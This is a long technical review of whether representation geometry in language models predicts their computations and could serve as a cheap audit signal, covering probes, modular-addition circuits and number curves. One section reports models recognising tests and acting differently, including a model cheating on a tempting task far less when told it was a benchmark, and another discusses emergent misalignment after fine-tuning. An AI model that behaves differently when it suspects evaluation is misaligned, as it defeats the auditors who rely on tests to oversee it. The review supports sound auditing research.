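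Hermann and colleagues found a similar effect in photographs. They trained ResNet-18 to classify birds in pictures where the background usually matched the type of bird. As the background became more predictive, accuracy on pictures with a mismatched background fell much more than an optimal classifier's would. Making the background smaller or removing its color reduced this drop. But these changes altered the pictures, so the experiment does not give a way to measure availability inside an existing model.

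### Does extractability count as geometry?

A linear decoder on frozen hidden states measures geometry, because it tests whether a flat boundary can separate the points that have a feature from those that don't, much as the critical dimension does for classes of images. The α's are also geometric, since they set how far apart the inputs lie along a direction. A decoder's final accuracy can miss this distance, because larger weights can compensate for a short one. Description length is more likely to reflect it, because it also depends on how quickly the classifier learns.

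Lovering and colleagues, however, updated all of the model's weights to learn each feature, so their measure also depends on how the network changes during training, which we can't determine from a set of vectors alone. This makes it closer to a trial fine-tuning run than to the offset or angle measurements. *ALVIN* (2024) instead used description length after training, to compare how extractable shortcuts had become under different ways of choosing training examples.

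The labels are a bigger obstacle for an auditor. Measuring the two description lengths in language data requires examples with both features, with neither, and with only the spurious feature, so the forecast cannot find a shortcut that nobody has thought of. An auditor who has examples with only the spurious feature can also fine-tune the model and test directly whether it gets them wrong. The forecast is therefore useful mainly when fine-tuning is expensive, or when a developer wants to know in advance roughly how many counterexamples to collect.

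### Irrelevant details in physics problems

No one seems to have repeated Lovering and colleagues' full design on a current large language model. Mishra, Sharma and Kumar (2026), in *Confidence Without Cause*, ask a related question about models that have finished training. They wrote 155 physics problems in four versions each, which differ only in a detail that cannot affect the answer. One problem asks for an object's kinetic energy and also mentions the laboratory's floor area. Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, an open model from Alibaba, gave the correct answer every time, but the probability it assigned to that answer was 2.8 times as high with a floor of 10 m² as with one of 80 m².

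A model counted as sensitive to a problem if changing the detail cut the probability of the correct answer by a factor of at least 1.65. Qwen was sensitive to 70 of 140 problems and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct to 32, including 25 that affected both models. The largest effects occurred when the irrelevant number was close to the answer, such as a torque of 6.9 when the answer was 6.928.

Mishra and colleagues then trained a linear probe to predict Qwen's sensitivity from its hidden states at the end of the prompt. They tested the probe on held-out problems and compared it with predictors that don't use hidden states. They also tried a probe trained to predict whether Qwen would answer correctly.

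| Predictor of sensitivity | AUROC |
|---|---|
| Probe for correctness | 0.766 |
| Probe for sensitivity, average of four versions | 0.760 |
| Probe for sensitivity, one version | 0.747 |
| Uncertainty about the next token | 0.727 |
| Comparing the outputs for two versions | 0.668 |
| Words in the prompt | 0.651 |
| The model's written reasoning | 0.599 |
| Another language model's judgment | 0.480 |

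The probe clearly beat the text-based predictors, but its lead over next-token uncertainty was within the margin of error. The uncertainty measure uses the same forward pass and needs no access to hidden states. The success of the correctness probe suggests that much of the signal reflects how hard the problem is, although the sensitivity probe still reached 0.738 after Mishra and colleagues removed what correctness explained.

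They also chose the best of 28 layers, and 71% of the test problems were similar in form to training problems. When they held out a whole area of physics, such as thermodynamics, the AUROC was 0.750, which was not significantly better than with shuffled labels (p = 0.368). A probe on DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-32B, a model trained to reason, reached 0.703 using the spread of its hidden states across versions.

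This prediction is made after the model has started running, because the model must process the prompt first, but before it writes its answer. For the probe that averages four versions, the model has to process all four, and by then an auditor who knows the answer could measure the sensitivity directly. The one-version probe is therefore more useful. However, it only predicts how much the model's confidence will change, which doesn't show which strategy the model is using, since a model can be sensitive while working through the right equation.

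Switching off four of Qwen's attention heads, the components that move information between positions, removed the sensitivity on a set of 20 problems. The same procedure had no reliable effect in Llama or DeepSeek.

### Forecasting how far a lesson will spread

Fine-tuning a current language model can pose the same problem on a larger scale. If every training example gives bad medical advice, a model could learn only to give bad medical advice, or it could learn to be harmful in general. Researchers call the second outcome emergent misalignment. In the best-known case, models fine-tuned on insecure code began to praise dictators. *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?* (Zhang, Weckauff et al., 2026) cites earlier work that found that models learn to be harmful in general much more easily than they learn the narrow behavior. The research on extractability gives reason to expect this result.

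Zhang and colleagues tested whether hidden states from before fine-tuning predict which questions will get harmful answers afterwards. They recorded the hidden states of two 32-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 models on each question, without an answer. A regression on these states accounted for 20% to 50% of the variation in alignment scores on held-out questions. The geometry before fine-tuning thus contains information about the outcome. But fitting the regression requires scores measured after fine-tuning. The scores also depended on the training data, so a regression fitted to one fine-tuned model may not work for another.

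*Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (Nadaf, 2026) compared Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct's hidden states, before any fine-tuning, as the model processed identical answers under two descriptions of the speaker, one reckless and one cautious. The differences lay along similar directions across four unrelated topics. Removing these directions throughout fine-tuning cut the share of misaligned answers from 27.7% to zero, but it also prevented the model from learning the narrow behavior in the training data. Removing random directions had no effect.

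Nadaf calculated how much the first update of fine-tuning would shift the model toward misaligned answers to each test question. The calculated shifts correlated at 0.77 to 0.80 with the shifts measured later, up to 375 updates into training. But they mostly predicted which questions shift easily under any training, including training on the same insecure code presented as teaching material. A first update on harmless chat shifted the model toward misaligned answers more than a first update on insecure code did, so an auditor could not use the measure to rank datasets by danger.

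Predictors based on behavior set a high standard for geometry. Hunter, Terry and colleagues (2026), in *Predicting how model propensities generalize out of distribution*, trained three models to show one trait at a time, such as cooperation or power-seeking, and measured how 23 other traits changed. The best predictor was the result of the same training on other models, with a rank correlation of 0.71. Instructing a model to show the trait, which requires no training, gave a correlation of 0.58. Forecasts by Claude Opus 5.5 reached about 0.35, and the models' predictions about themselves reached 0.24.

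A few test questions after fine-tuning can be even more informative. In *Is Persona Generalization Predictable?*, Mukherjee, Goel and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned five models on unsafe advice or flattery in one subject and measured how often the behavior appeared in others. For each pair of subjects, the rate in the training subject and the rate in the other subject fell close to a single line when plotted on a suitable scale. When they fitted the line to four models and predicted the fifth, the median r² was 0.67 for unsafe advice and 0.94 for flattery. Training only the last few layers made unsafe advice less common in other subjects for the same rate in the training subject, so the line also depends on which layers are trained.

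## Can the same geometry go with different computations?

The same geometry can go with different computations. Feucht, Haklay and colleagues found in *Arithmetic in the Wild* (2026) that Llama-3.1-8B represents the months of the year as points on a circle. To find the month six months after August, it adds 6 and 8 to get 14 and then converts 14 into February, rather than moving six steps around the circle as the geometry would suggest.

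Networks that share the same geometry but compute differently are a problem for every purely geometric predictor. Offsets, clusters, angles and dimension are all properties of a set of vectors, so any measure based only on the vectors must give the same score to two networks that have the same vectors but process them differently. Geometry could still predict strategy well on average if training rarely produces such pairs. The best-known candidate pair comes from modular addition, where numbers wrap around as on a clock.

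### Clock and Pizza

In *The Clock and the Pizza*, Zhong, Liu and colleagues (2023) trained small transformers to add numbers modulo 59. They describe two networks in detail, both of which placed the number embeddings on circles, the wraparound counterpart of the parallelograms in ordinary addition. But Zhong and colleagues concluded that the two networks used different algorithms, which they named Clock and Pizza.

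A clock with 12 numbers is enough to show the difference. Each number *a* sits at the angle $\theta_a$ = 30*a* degrees, with coordinates $(\cos\theta_a, \sin\theta_a)$. To add 1 and 3, the network starts from the points (0.87, 0.5) and (0, 1). The correct answer, 4, is at (−0.5, 0.87).

The Clock algorithm adds the two angles, which it does by multiplying coordinates:

$$x = \cos\theta_a\cos\theta_b - \sin\theta_a\sin\theta_b, \qquad y = \cos\theta_a\sin\theta_b + \sin\theta_a\cos\theta_b$$

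For 1 and 3, *x* is 0.87 × 0 − 0.5 × 1 = −0.5, and *y* is 0.87 × 1 + 0.5 × 0 = 0.87. This is the position of 4. The network then scores each possible answer by how well its position matches the result.

The Pizza algorithm averages the two points instead, which gives (0.43, 0.75). This point lies inside the circle at an angle of 60 degrees, half the angle of the correct answer. The average of 0 and 4 lies in the same direction, at (0.25, 0.43), and the average of 6 and 10 lies directly opposite, at (−0.25, −0.43). All pairs that add up to 4 have their average on this one line through the center. Every other answer has its own line, like the cuts in a pizza, so the network only has to work out which line a point is on. Zhong and colleagues give a simple way to do this with absolute values, where (*x*, *y*) is now the average:

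$$\alpha = |x| - |y|, \qquad \beta = \frac{|x+y| - |x-y|}{\sqrt{2}}$$

For 1 and 3, this gives (−0.32, 0.61), which is at about 117 degrees. The closest number is 4, at 120 degrees. The pair 6 and 10 gives a point in the same direction, because opposite points have the same absolute values.

Pizza, unlike Clock, has trouble with numbers that are opposite each other on the circle. The numbers 5 and 11 are opposite, so their average is the center of the circle, which lies on every line. The numbers 1 and 7 have a different sum, but their average is also the center. With 59 numbers, no two are exactly opposite, but some pairs come close. The Pizza network compensates by using several circles that arrange the numbers in different orders. When Zhong and colleagues left it only one circle, it got 32.8% of sums right.

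### Tests that separate the two

The algorithms give different scores to a possible answer *c*. If *w* is the angle between neighboring numbers, the scores are

$$Q_{\text{Clock}} = \cos\big(w(a+b-c)\big), \qquad Q_{\text{Pizza}} = \Big|\cos\frac{w(a-b)}{2}\Big|\cos\big(w(a+b-c)\big)$$

Only Pizza's score for the correct answer depends on the difference between *a* and *b*. Zhong and colleagues turned this into a measure called distance irrelevance. They take all pairs with the same difference, calculate how much the correct answer's score varies among them, average this over all differences, and divide by the variation across all pairs. The result is near 0 if the difference determines the score.

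Another test, gradient symmetricity, uses cosine similarity to compare how the scores respond to small changes in the vector for *a* and in the vector for *b*. The two responses are the same in Pizza, because it adds the vectors, but generally differ in Clock, because it multiplies their coordinates.

| Test | Pizza network | Clock network |
|---|---|---|
| Distance irrelevance | 0.17 | 0.85 |
| Gradient symmetricity | 0.99 | 0.33 |
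| Accuracy with only three circles | 91.4% | 100% |

Zhong and colleagues also compared the Pizza network's scores with both formulas, one circle at a time. The Pizza formula accounted for 99% of the variation and the Clock formula for 75%. The Clock formula can fit this well without being the right algorithm because the two formulas have a lot in common. *Grokking Can Be Steered* (2026) calculates that the Clock pattern accounts for 81% of the variation in artificial scores made purely from the Pizza formula. A good fit to one formula is therefore weak evidence that a network uses it, unless the other formula fits worse.

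All of these tests run the network and examine its outputs, not just the arrangement of its embeddings, which was circular in both cases. The network's design was more informative than that arrangement. The Clock network had standard attention, which lets a transformer weigh some positions more than others, while the Pizza network gave every position equal weight. When Zhong and colleagues varied the strength of attention between these two settings, networks with circular embeddings switched fairly sharply from Pizza to Clock.

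### One algorithm after all?

Moisescu-Pareja, McCracken and colleagues (2025), in *On the Geometry and Topology of Representations*, dispute that the two designs learn different algorithms. They looked one step past the embeddings, at the neurons that receive the output of attention. In the first such layer, most neurons respond to each number with a simple wave:

$$N(a,b) = \cos(\theta_a + \phi_L) + \cos(\theta_b + \phi_R)$$

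The phases $\phi_L$ and $\phi_R$ set where each wave peaks. If both phases equal the same value φ, the formula becomes

$$N(a,b) = (\cos\theta_a + \cos\theta_b)\cos\phi - (\sin\theta_a + \sin\theta_b)\sin\phi$$

The neuron then depends only on the sum of the two points, which is twice Pizza's average. The responses of many such neurons to all pairs of numbers form a flat disc when plotted together. If the phases are independent, the neurons keep the two numbers' coordinates separate, and the responses form a torus, the surface of a doughnut. Neither case produces the circle of added angles that the Clock algorithm requires.

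Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues trained 703 networks of each of four designs, including Zhong and colleagues' two. Both of those designs mostly produced discs. So did the original Clock network, which they downloaded and re-examined. Its neurons also responded most strongly when the two numbers were close together, although dependence on the difference between the numbers was supposed to distinguish Pizza from Clock. Neither distance irrelevance nor gradient symmetricity could always tell the two designs apart in the new networks. They conclude that both designs implement the same algorithm, and that the Clock circuit is possible in theory but does not arise naturally.

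The evidence supports a slightly weaker conclusion, that the designs are much more alike than Zhong and colleagues thought but not identical. Average gradient symmetricity still differed considerably between them. With standard attention, a few neurons also responded to the angle of the sum, as Clock would predict.

McCracken, Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues (2025) argue in *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* that, at a more abstract level, the networks share one algorithm. They start from the Chinese remainder theorem, which lets us identify a number from its remainders. For example, 4 is the only number from 0 to 11 that leaves a remainder of 1 when divided by 3 and 0 when divided by 4. In their account, each circle in a network similarly narrows the answer to a group of candidates, and combining a few circles leaves only one. The number of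 circles needed grows with the logarithm of the modulus. They found that networks of several designs and depths fit this description.

McCracken and colleagues compare their algorithm to a standard search procedure that programmers can implement with different data structures, and they accept that different circuits may compute the algorithm's steps. Whether two networks use "the same algorithm" therefore depends on how detailed the description of the algorithm is.

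The objection still partly holds after the reanalysis. One of the four designs receives the two embeddings side by side instead of added together. Its embeddings can also place the numbers on a circle, but its first layer forms a torus, and its scores depend much less on the difference between the numbers. An observer could distinguish it from the other designs using the next layer's responses, but not using the embeddings alone. This is a bigger problem for predictors that use only embeddings and unembeddings, such as the constant offset, than for predictors that use hidden states.

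Confusing Clock with Pizza would also do little harm in an audit, because both are general methods that work for sums the network has never seen. It would be much worse if the same geometry appeared with a general method in one network and memorized answers in another. None of these studies reports such a pair of networks.

### A curve that the model uses

Language models often represent ordered quantities along curves. *When Models Manipulate Manifolds* (Gurnee, Ameisen and colleagues, 2026) describes a case where the curve is essential. ("Manifold" is the mathematical term for such a curve or surface.) The paper examines how Claude 3.5 Haiku breaks lines in text of a fixed width. The model has to track the current line's length in characters, infer the maximum length from earlier lines, and determine whether the next word will fit.

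Gurnee and colleagues averaged the hidden states for each character count from 1 to 150. The averages form a twisting curve, and six dimensions capture 95% of its variance. A linear predictor can also recover the count from the hidden states with an r² of 0.985, so a researcher who looked only at that result might have concluded that the counts lie on a straight line.

Certain attention heads detect the end of a line by rotating the curve for the current count to line it up with the curve for the line width. The match is best when the count is slightly below the width, so the heads respond most strongly as the limit approaches. Each head responds to a different distance from the limit, and together they give a precise estimate of the space left.

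A straight line would not work for this, because comparing two positions on a line amounts to multiplying them. A count of 45 with a width of 50 would give 2,250, and a count of 60 with a width of 100 would give 6,000, although the second line of text has far more space left.

Gurnee and colleagues tested the curve's role by intervening on the model. When they replaced the count within the six dimensions, the model changed its decision about whether to break the line. Removing those dimensions made its predictions much worse only where the next token was a line break. In *Do Sparse Autoencoders Capture Concept Manifolds?*, Bhalla, Fel and colleagues (2026) moved hidden states along curves for quantities such as temperature, and the model's answers changed smoothly.

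### A curve that the model mostly ignores

Hindupur, Orgad and colleagues (2026) found the opposite in *When Models Don't Manipulate Manifolds*, where they asked Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct for the larger of two numbers. The model's hidden states for numbers also lie on a curve, but a single straight direction was enough to control the comparison.

In one example, they ran the model on 60 and 10, then on 3 and 10, and copied the first number's position along this direction from the first run into the second. The model then answered 3, because it treated the first number as the larger one but read its value from the prompt. This kind of patch worked in 94% of held-out cases with two-digit numbers.

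An attention head copies the first number to the position of the second, where the model represents each number along its own direction. Some neurons in the next layer compare the numbers within limited ranges, and neurons in the layer after that combine the results into a single answer. Hindupur and colleagues identified 12 neurons that do much of this work. They caution that their experiments show the straight directions are sufficient but not that they are necessary, so the curve may still contribute.

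The difference between the tasks probably explains the different results. To find the larger of two numbers, a model needs only their order, which a straight line can represent. To break a line of text, it needs to know whether a difference is close to zero, and it must distinguish 150 positions precisely. Someone who saw only that a model represents numbers along a curve could not tell which task it uses the curve for.

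One curve can serve two operations at once. In *On the Dissociation of Order and Identity in Number Manifold Representations*, Hindupur, Fel and Ba (2026) trained a very small attention model to output the largest number so far in a sequence. Its embeddings formed a curve stretched along one main direction. The model used that direction to determine which number was largest, and the remaining directions to determine which number to output.

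They tested this by replacing one part of a number's vector with the same part of a larger number's vector. Replacing the main direction made the model treat the number as larger at 40% of the relevant positions, but the model output the larger number at under 1%. Replacing the remaining directions made the model output the larger number at 92% of positions, but changed which position it selected at under 3%. A linear predictor trained to read the number's value was accurate (r² = 0.981), but its direction had a cosine similarity of only 0.216 with the one the model used to compare numbers. An accurate predictor can therefore identify a different direction from the one the model uses.

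Llama's handling of months is the clearest example of geometry that suggests the wrong algorithm. When Feucht and colleagues copied part of the hidden state for "six months after August" into an ordinary addition prompt, the model tended to output 14 (8 + 6), or sometimes 114. Sums of 3 and 15 led to different outputs, although both correspond to March. The patch still produced the correct sum in 63% of cases where the model got the month wrong, as with "twenty months after October".

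The model computes the sum in layer 18, at the last token of the question. Feucht and colleagues found the circle of months at the word "August" throughout the network, but at the last token they could not reliably find one until layers 22 to 25. In layer 18, they found other circles that repeat every 2, 5 or 10 numbers, which fits decimal arithmetic. Changing the model's position on these circles changed its answers as expected. The geometry in layer 18 matched the algorithm, but they first had to locate that layer with causal experiments.

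### Features that barely show

A network can also rely on a feature that hardly affects its geometry. *Representation biases* (Lampinen, Chan and colleagues, 2025) describes a small network trained to output two features of its input, an easy one that needed only a linear calculation and a hard one that was highly nonlinear. The network computed both perfectly on new inputs. But in the last layer before the output, the easy feature accounted for over 50% of the variance in the hidden states and the hard one for only about 5%.

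Measures such as the participation ratio are based on variance, so they mostly reflect the easy feature. Suppose one direction has 50% of the variance and encodes the easy feature, and ten others have 5% each, one of which encodes the hard feature. The participation ratio is 3.6. Removing the easy feature would raise it to 10, but removing the hard feature, which is half of what the network learned to do, would lower it only to 3.3.

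Comparisons between networks can mislead for the same reason. A network trained on both features looked very similar to one trained only on the easy feature, and very different from one trained only on the hard one. Networks trained on the same hard tasks resembled one another less than they resembled networks trained on easier tasks.

Lampinen and colleagues trace the imbalance partly to the order of learning. Networks tend to learn easy features first, and features learned early take up more of the variance. Training on the hard feature first narrowed the gap. Networks can also represent a complicated feature in more ways, so its variance tends to spread over more directions.

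This result complicates the research on extractability, which found that networks often rely on the easier of two features when either would do. Lampinen and colleagues' network needed both features, so it used the hard one even though that feature accounted for a small share of the variance. Causal experiments help, but researchers usually choose what to intervene on with methods that favor high-variance features, so they may confirm that one feature matters and still miss another.

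### Computing on encrypted representations

In principle, a system's representation geometry can be completely unrelated to its computation. Lampinen and colleagues give the example of homomorphic encryption, which allows calculation on encrypted data without decrypting it. In a toy version, the data's owner has a secret number, here 101, and encrypts each bit (0 or 1) by adding a small random even number and a random multiple of 101. A 1 might become 1 + 6 + 707 = 714, and a 0 might become 0 + 4 + 505 = 509.

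Someone who doesn't know the secret number can still add the two encrypted values to get 1,223. The owner divides this by 101 and gets a remainder of 11, which is odd, so the sum of the bits is 1. Someone without the secret number can also multiply the encrypted values to get 363,426. Dividing this by 101 leaves a remainder of 28, which is even, so the product of the bits is 0. Encrypting the same bit again would usually give a different number, so equal bits need not have similar encrypted values.

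A network that worked this way could identify a book's author and use that to find the author's year of birth, but its hidden states for books by the same author would not cluster, so cohesion would be low. A researcher using the logit lens would not find the author either, and would label the computation direct.

Much simpler changes can also alter the geometry of a network's representations without altering its output. Suppose a layer produces the hidden states (1, 1) and (1, −1), which are at right angles. If we multiply the first coordinate by 10 and make the next layer divide it by 10, the network's output stays the same. But the hidden states are now (10, 1) and (10, −1), with a cosine similarity of 0.98.

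Braun, Grant and Saxe (2025) analyze this freedom mathematically for two-layer linear networks in *Not all solutions are created equal*. They find that two networks can compute the same function with different representations, or different functions with similar ones. But networks that tolerate small random changes to their weights have much less freedom and must use representations specific to their task. The example suggests why, since once the first coordinate is ten times as large, a small error in the next layer's weight for it changes the output ten times as much.

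Trained networks may rarely separate geometry from computation as fully as homomorphic encryption does. Lampinen and colleagues note that this encryption is too slow for many practical uses, and suggest that similar constraints push networks toward simpler representations. Separately trained networks also often develop similar representations, which would be surprising if any arrangement were equally likely. But this is weaker evidence than it seems, because the representations may be similar mainly in the easy features that dominate the comparison.

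These constraints make an encrypted author unlikely in a language model, but they do not prevent smaller mismatches between geometry and computation. Llama's circle of months and Qwen's curve of numbers both arose in ordinary training, and neither shape was enough to predict how the model would calculate its answer.

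## Could geometry serve as a cheap audit signal?

Geometry could help an auditor choose which tasks to test first, but it can't replace the tests. Several geometric measurements rank tasks or questions better than guessing and need little computing power. But most need labeled data and tuning, which can require more resources than the measurements save in computation. In several comparisons, simpler signals did as well or better.

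### What an auditor needs from a signal

*Will it become harder to oversee AI systems?* (May 2026), from the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI), lists three parts of oversight: auditing models before release, monitoring them in use and investigating incidents afterwards. A signal that takes little effort to compute would be most useful at the start of an audit. Tracing how a model computes an answer takes an expert's time, and a model can do far more tasks than anyone could trace. A signal that ranked tasks or models by risk would let the auditor examine the riskiest first.

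To use such a ranking, an auditor has to know how much compute the signal takes, how often it misses a problem and how often it raises a false alarm. These error rates must also hold for models the signal was not tuned on, because an audit usually concerns a new model.

*Rigorous Interpretation Is a Form of Evaluation* (Lee, Liu and colleagues, 2026) similarly argues that claims about a model's internals can serve as evaluation only if they are falsifiable, reproducible and predictive. One of its examples is a neuron that makes a translation model choose a masculine word. If every doctor in the data is a man and every man is a doctor, the neuron could be responding to either property. Only data that separates the two can show whether the model infers gender from profession. A high constant-offset score is ambiguous in the same way. On the 12 tasks tested so far, it could reflect a direct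 route from question to answer or just answers that lie close together.

### Measuring a model that may suspect a test

Geometry is more attractive as an audit signal because models often recognize ordinary tests, and some then behave differently. According to cheema's *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (2026), Anthropic's audit of Claude Mythos 5.2 found that the model's suspicion that it was being tested shaped a substantive choice in 43% of the transcripts, compared with 32% to 36% for three earlier models. AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) adds that several properties that make AI systems possible to monitor are weakening.

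*Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness* (peralice, 2026) describes a tentative experiment that gave Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 a task designed to tempt it into cheating. The model cheated in 34% of runs, but in only 7% when the prompt began with a sentence explaining that the environment was part of a benchmark of agent behavior. The same sentence lowered the previous version's rate only from 57% to 53% (Fable 5.1).

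Suspecting a test doesn't always make a model look better. Hsu and Arnesen (2026), in *Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness*, compared six models in safety tests and in similar real-use situations, and all six did worse in the tests. Telling a model it was being tested made no significant difference. Telling it what the test was for improved its results when the description was right and worsened them when it was wrong. The sentence in the Fable experiment also hinted at the test's purpose, so the two findings may be compatible.

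Measuring a model without giving it the task avoids this problem, because the model has no test to recognize. Only the static predictors, such as the offset and effective rank, avoid it completely. Measuring compositional interference requires running the model on component questions, although a question about who wrote *1984* is unlikely to look like a safety test. Calibration can also bring the problem back, because a predictor tuned on a model's answers to test questions will forecast its test behavior even if the model answers differently in real use.

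We also don't know how much this advantage matters for the predictors we have. The studies of offsets, cohesion and interference used factual questions, arithmetic and artificial commands. A model is unlikely to look up a birth year differently because a prompt looks like a test. The advantage would matter more for behavior such as cheating, which those studies did not cover.

### Features that the model uses

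An auditor who is willing to run the model has other options. Huang, Tao and colleagues (2025), in *Internal Causal Mechanisms Robustly Predict Language Model Out-of-Distribution Behaviors*, compared several ways to predict whether a model's answer is correct, mostly in Llama-3-8B-Instruct. They used five tasks:

- picking the name that appears only once in a short story
- deciding whether a price lies between two limits
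- naming the country a city is in
- answering multiple-choice exam questions
- following an instruction to pretend not to know the Harry Potter books

Each method was tuned on ordinary versions of the tasks and then tested on altered ones, for example with Chinese names or a different currency sign.

Their best method, counterfactual simulation, is a form of activation patching. Suppose a story mentions Anna and Ben, and then Ben gives something to someone. To answer "Anna", the model works out that the name it needs is in the first position. Huang and colleagues first use questions the model answers correctly to find the directions *Q* in its hidden states that encode this position. For a new question, they take the part of the hidden state along those directions and insert it into runs on other questions:

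$$h_{\text{patched}} = (I - Q^\top Q)\,h_{\text{known}} + Q^\top Q\,h_{\text{new}}$$

Here $h_{\text{known}}$ comes from a question the model is known to answer correctly, and $h_{\text{new}}$ comes from the new question. If the model answered "Anna" because it had encoded "first position", the patched runs should also give the first name in their own stories. The more often they do, the more likely the model's answer to the new question is right. This check doesn't require knowing the correct answer to the new question.

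The table compares this method with three others on seven of the ten altered tasks. Both probes use hidden states to predict whether the answer will be correct. All figures are AUROCs, and the confidence figures show the best of four versions.

| Altered task | Model's confidence | Probe at end of prompt | Probe where the model encodes the key variable | Counterfactual simulation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
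| Names, in Chinese | 0.767 | 0.607 | 0.806 | 0.997 |
| Prices, new currency sign | 0.631 | 0.627 | 0.693 | 0.856 |
| Cities, another language | 0.908 | 0.808 | 0.910 | 0.939 |
| Cities, examples from one country | 0.739 | 0.858 | 0.917 | 0.931 |
| Exam questions, distracting option | 0.770 | 0.694 | 0.694 | 0.810 |
| Harry Potter, longer passage | 0.931 | 0.830 | 0.828 | 0.860 |
| Harry Potter, rephrased | 0.739 | 0.648 | 0.650 | 0.772 |

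Counterfactual simulation did best on eight of the ten altered tasks. The comparison between the two probes is more relevant to geometry, because both use the same kind of classifier and differ only in which hidden states they use. On the name, price and city tasks, the probe did better when it used hidden states from where the model encodes the variable needed for the answer. On the exam and Harry Potter tasks, the model encodes that variable at the end of the prompt, so the two probes are nearly identical.

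The probe at the end of the prompt scored 0.955 on the ordinary price task but 0.627 when the currency sign changed. An auditor who had calibrated it on dollar prices would have greatly overestimated its accuracy on prices with the new sign.

Choosing hidden states that affect the answer doesn't always help either. Huang and colleagues found that some representations in early layers strongly affected the output but predicted errors poorly, probably because the model computes them whether or not it answers correctly. Similarly, a model can find the intermediate result of a two-hop question, such as the author, and still fail to find the birth year.

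Counterfactual simulation also takes a lot of work and computation. Someone has to propose how the model solves the task and locate the relevant variable, and each prediction then requires several patched runs. Huang and colleagues tested it on a 13-billion-parameter model for the city task, where it reached 0.877, compared with 0.649 for the best confidence measure. They didn't try it on a 70-billion-parameter model because it would have taken too much computing power.

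### A pattern that predicts without causing

A signal can predict what a model will do even if it plays no part in the model's computation. In *Can Interpretation Predict Behavior on Unseen Data?*, Li, Kaufmann and colleagues (2025) trained 270 small transformers to classify strings of brackets. Two rules fit the training data equally well. One accepts a string if it has as many opening as closing brackets, and the other also requires them to be properly nested. Both accept "(())" and reject "(()", but only the counting rule accepts "))((". The training data contained no strings like the last one. Every model was at least 99% accurate on familiar strings, whichever rule it had learned, so that accuracy couldn't be used to tell which rule it was.

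Li and colleagues looked for signs of the nesting rule in how the models processed familiar strings. In some models, an attention head distinguished the positions where closing brackets had so far outnumbered opening ones, which never happens in a properly nested string. Among the 180 models with two or three layers, 96% of those with such a head mostly followed the nesting rule on the new strings. Of the models that followed the rule, 32% had no such head.

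Li and colleagues then removed the attention patterns by making every head attend equally to all earlier positions. Some models with these heads then followed the nesting rule less, but models with the more common type of head followed it more. Having that type of head therefore predicted that a model would follow the nesting rule, even though the head's attention pattern made the model follow it less. They suggest that this type of head may be a side effect of learning the rule.

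This need not contradict the finding that features with a causal role predict best, because the two studies make different comparisons. Huang and colleagues predicted which questions one model would get wrong, while Li and colleagues predicted which of many similarly trained models had learned a rule. A side effect can reveal whether a model has learned the rule as long as training keeps producing the two together.

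The sign is less reliable for models trained with new settings. When Li and colleagues tested it on held-out models trained with familiar settings, its AUROC was 0.85. When they held out every model with a particular depth and weight decay, it fell to 0.73. A classifier using simple attention statistics fell from 0.88 to 0.75. Predicting from the training settings alone gave 0.95 in the first test, better than either internal signal, but only 0.54 in the second. An auditor who knows how a developer trained many similar models may therefore not need to examine their internals, but internal signals are more useful when the setup is unfamiliar.

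A second experiment shows how a fairly high precision can overstate a signal's value. Li and colleagues examined 79 language models of about 19 million parameters that turn statements into questions. The models could learn to move either the first auxiliary verb or the main clause's auxiliary to the front. An attention head that attended to the main clause's auxiliary was present in 59 models and predicted the second rule with a precision of 76%. The head was present in 85% of the models that followed this rule. These figures imply that about 53 of the 79 models, or 67%, followed the rule overall, so finding the head raises the probability from 67% to 76%. About eight of the 20 models without the head also followed the rule.

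### Signals that need no access to the model's internals

Many auditors and app developers can only send a model questions and read its answers. Pandey, Pandey and Raghu (2026), in *Confidently Wrong, Silently So*, audited an Apple model with about 3 billion parameters that runs on the user's device and is available to app developers. They looked for a low-effort way to tell its wrong answers from its right ones.

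On trivia questions, AUROC was no higher than 0.56 for the model's stated confidence, the balance of hedging and checking in its written reasoning, a combination of the two, or the length of its response. On math problems, length reached 0.68, and the others stayed below 0.60. The model's stated confidence was nearly useless because it averaged about 99% whether or not the answer was right.

Asking the same question five times and checking whether the answers agreed worked better, with an AUROC of 0.75 on trivia and 0.79 on math. Pandey and colleagues then built a wrapper that declines to answer when the responses disagree. Confidently invented answers to questions with false premises fell from 75% to 3%, and accuracy on the questions the wrapper answered rose from 43% to 83%. However, the wrapper needs several responses per question and leaves more questions unanswered.

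They did not test geometry, which would have required hidden states that Apple's interface does not provide. The closest comparison is in Mishra and colleagues' study, where uncertainty about the next token did almost as well on physics problems as a probe on hidden states. Repeated sampling also can't show whether a model used a shortcut, because a model that has memorized an author's birth year will give it every time, and so may one that first identifies the author and then recalls the year.

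Querying a model can reveal a shortcut if it affects some of the answers. Liu and Yang (2026), in *Computation, not weight access*, trained small networks to predict deaths among simulated patients with bleeding around the brain. For one network, they falsified the training data so that women farmers over 65 appeared to die less often than they did. They then asked OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra to find groups of patients whose predicted risk did not fit their other characteristics.

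With a tool for running calculations, Astra found the affected group in all six runs, including three where it could only ask the network for predictions and couldn't inspect its weights. In six more runs on a network without the bias, it raised one false alarm, in a run with access to the weights. Across a wider set of networks with up to 38,401 weights, it recovered the planted relationship in all 39 runs, and access to the weights made no measurable difference. Without the tool, it became unreliable at 3,457 weights.

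A script without a language model found the biased group in under a second, though it put the age limit at 70 instead of 65. Liu and Yang point out that they designed the script's search knowing what kind of group to look for, while Astra designed its own.

These networks are much easier to query exhaustively than a language model. Each has at most 20 inputs, all numeric, so a program can try a wide range of patients in seconds. The planted bias also changed the predictions. By contrast, two language models that reach "1971" by different routes give the same answer. To tell them apart, an auditor without access to their internals would need a question on which the routes lead to different answers. Editing a fact, such as the author of a book, can provide one, because only a model that works through the author should then change its answer.

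### What each signal costs

Generating a long answer takes many forward passes. The table includes only the computation needed to apply each signal, and the last column lists what an auditor needs to interpret the score.

| Signal | Access | Labels | Runs of the model | Calibration |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Constant offset | Embedding and unembedding weights | About 100 correct answers per task | None | Tasks with a known strategy |
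| Effective rank | Unembedding weights | None | None | Models with similar training settings |
| Cohesion | Hidden states | The intermediate result of each question | One pass per question | Patching to find the layer and position |
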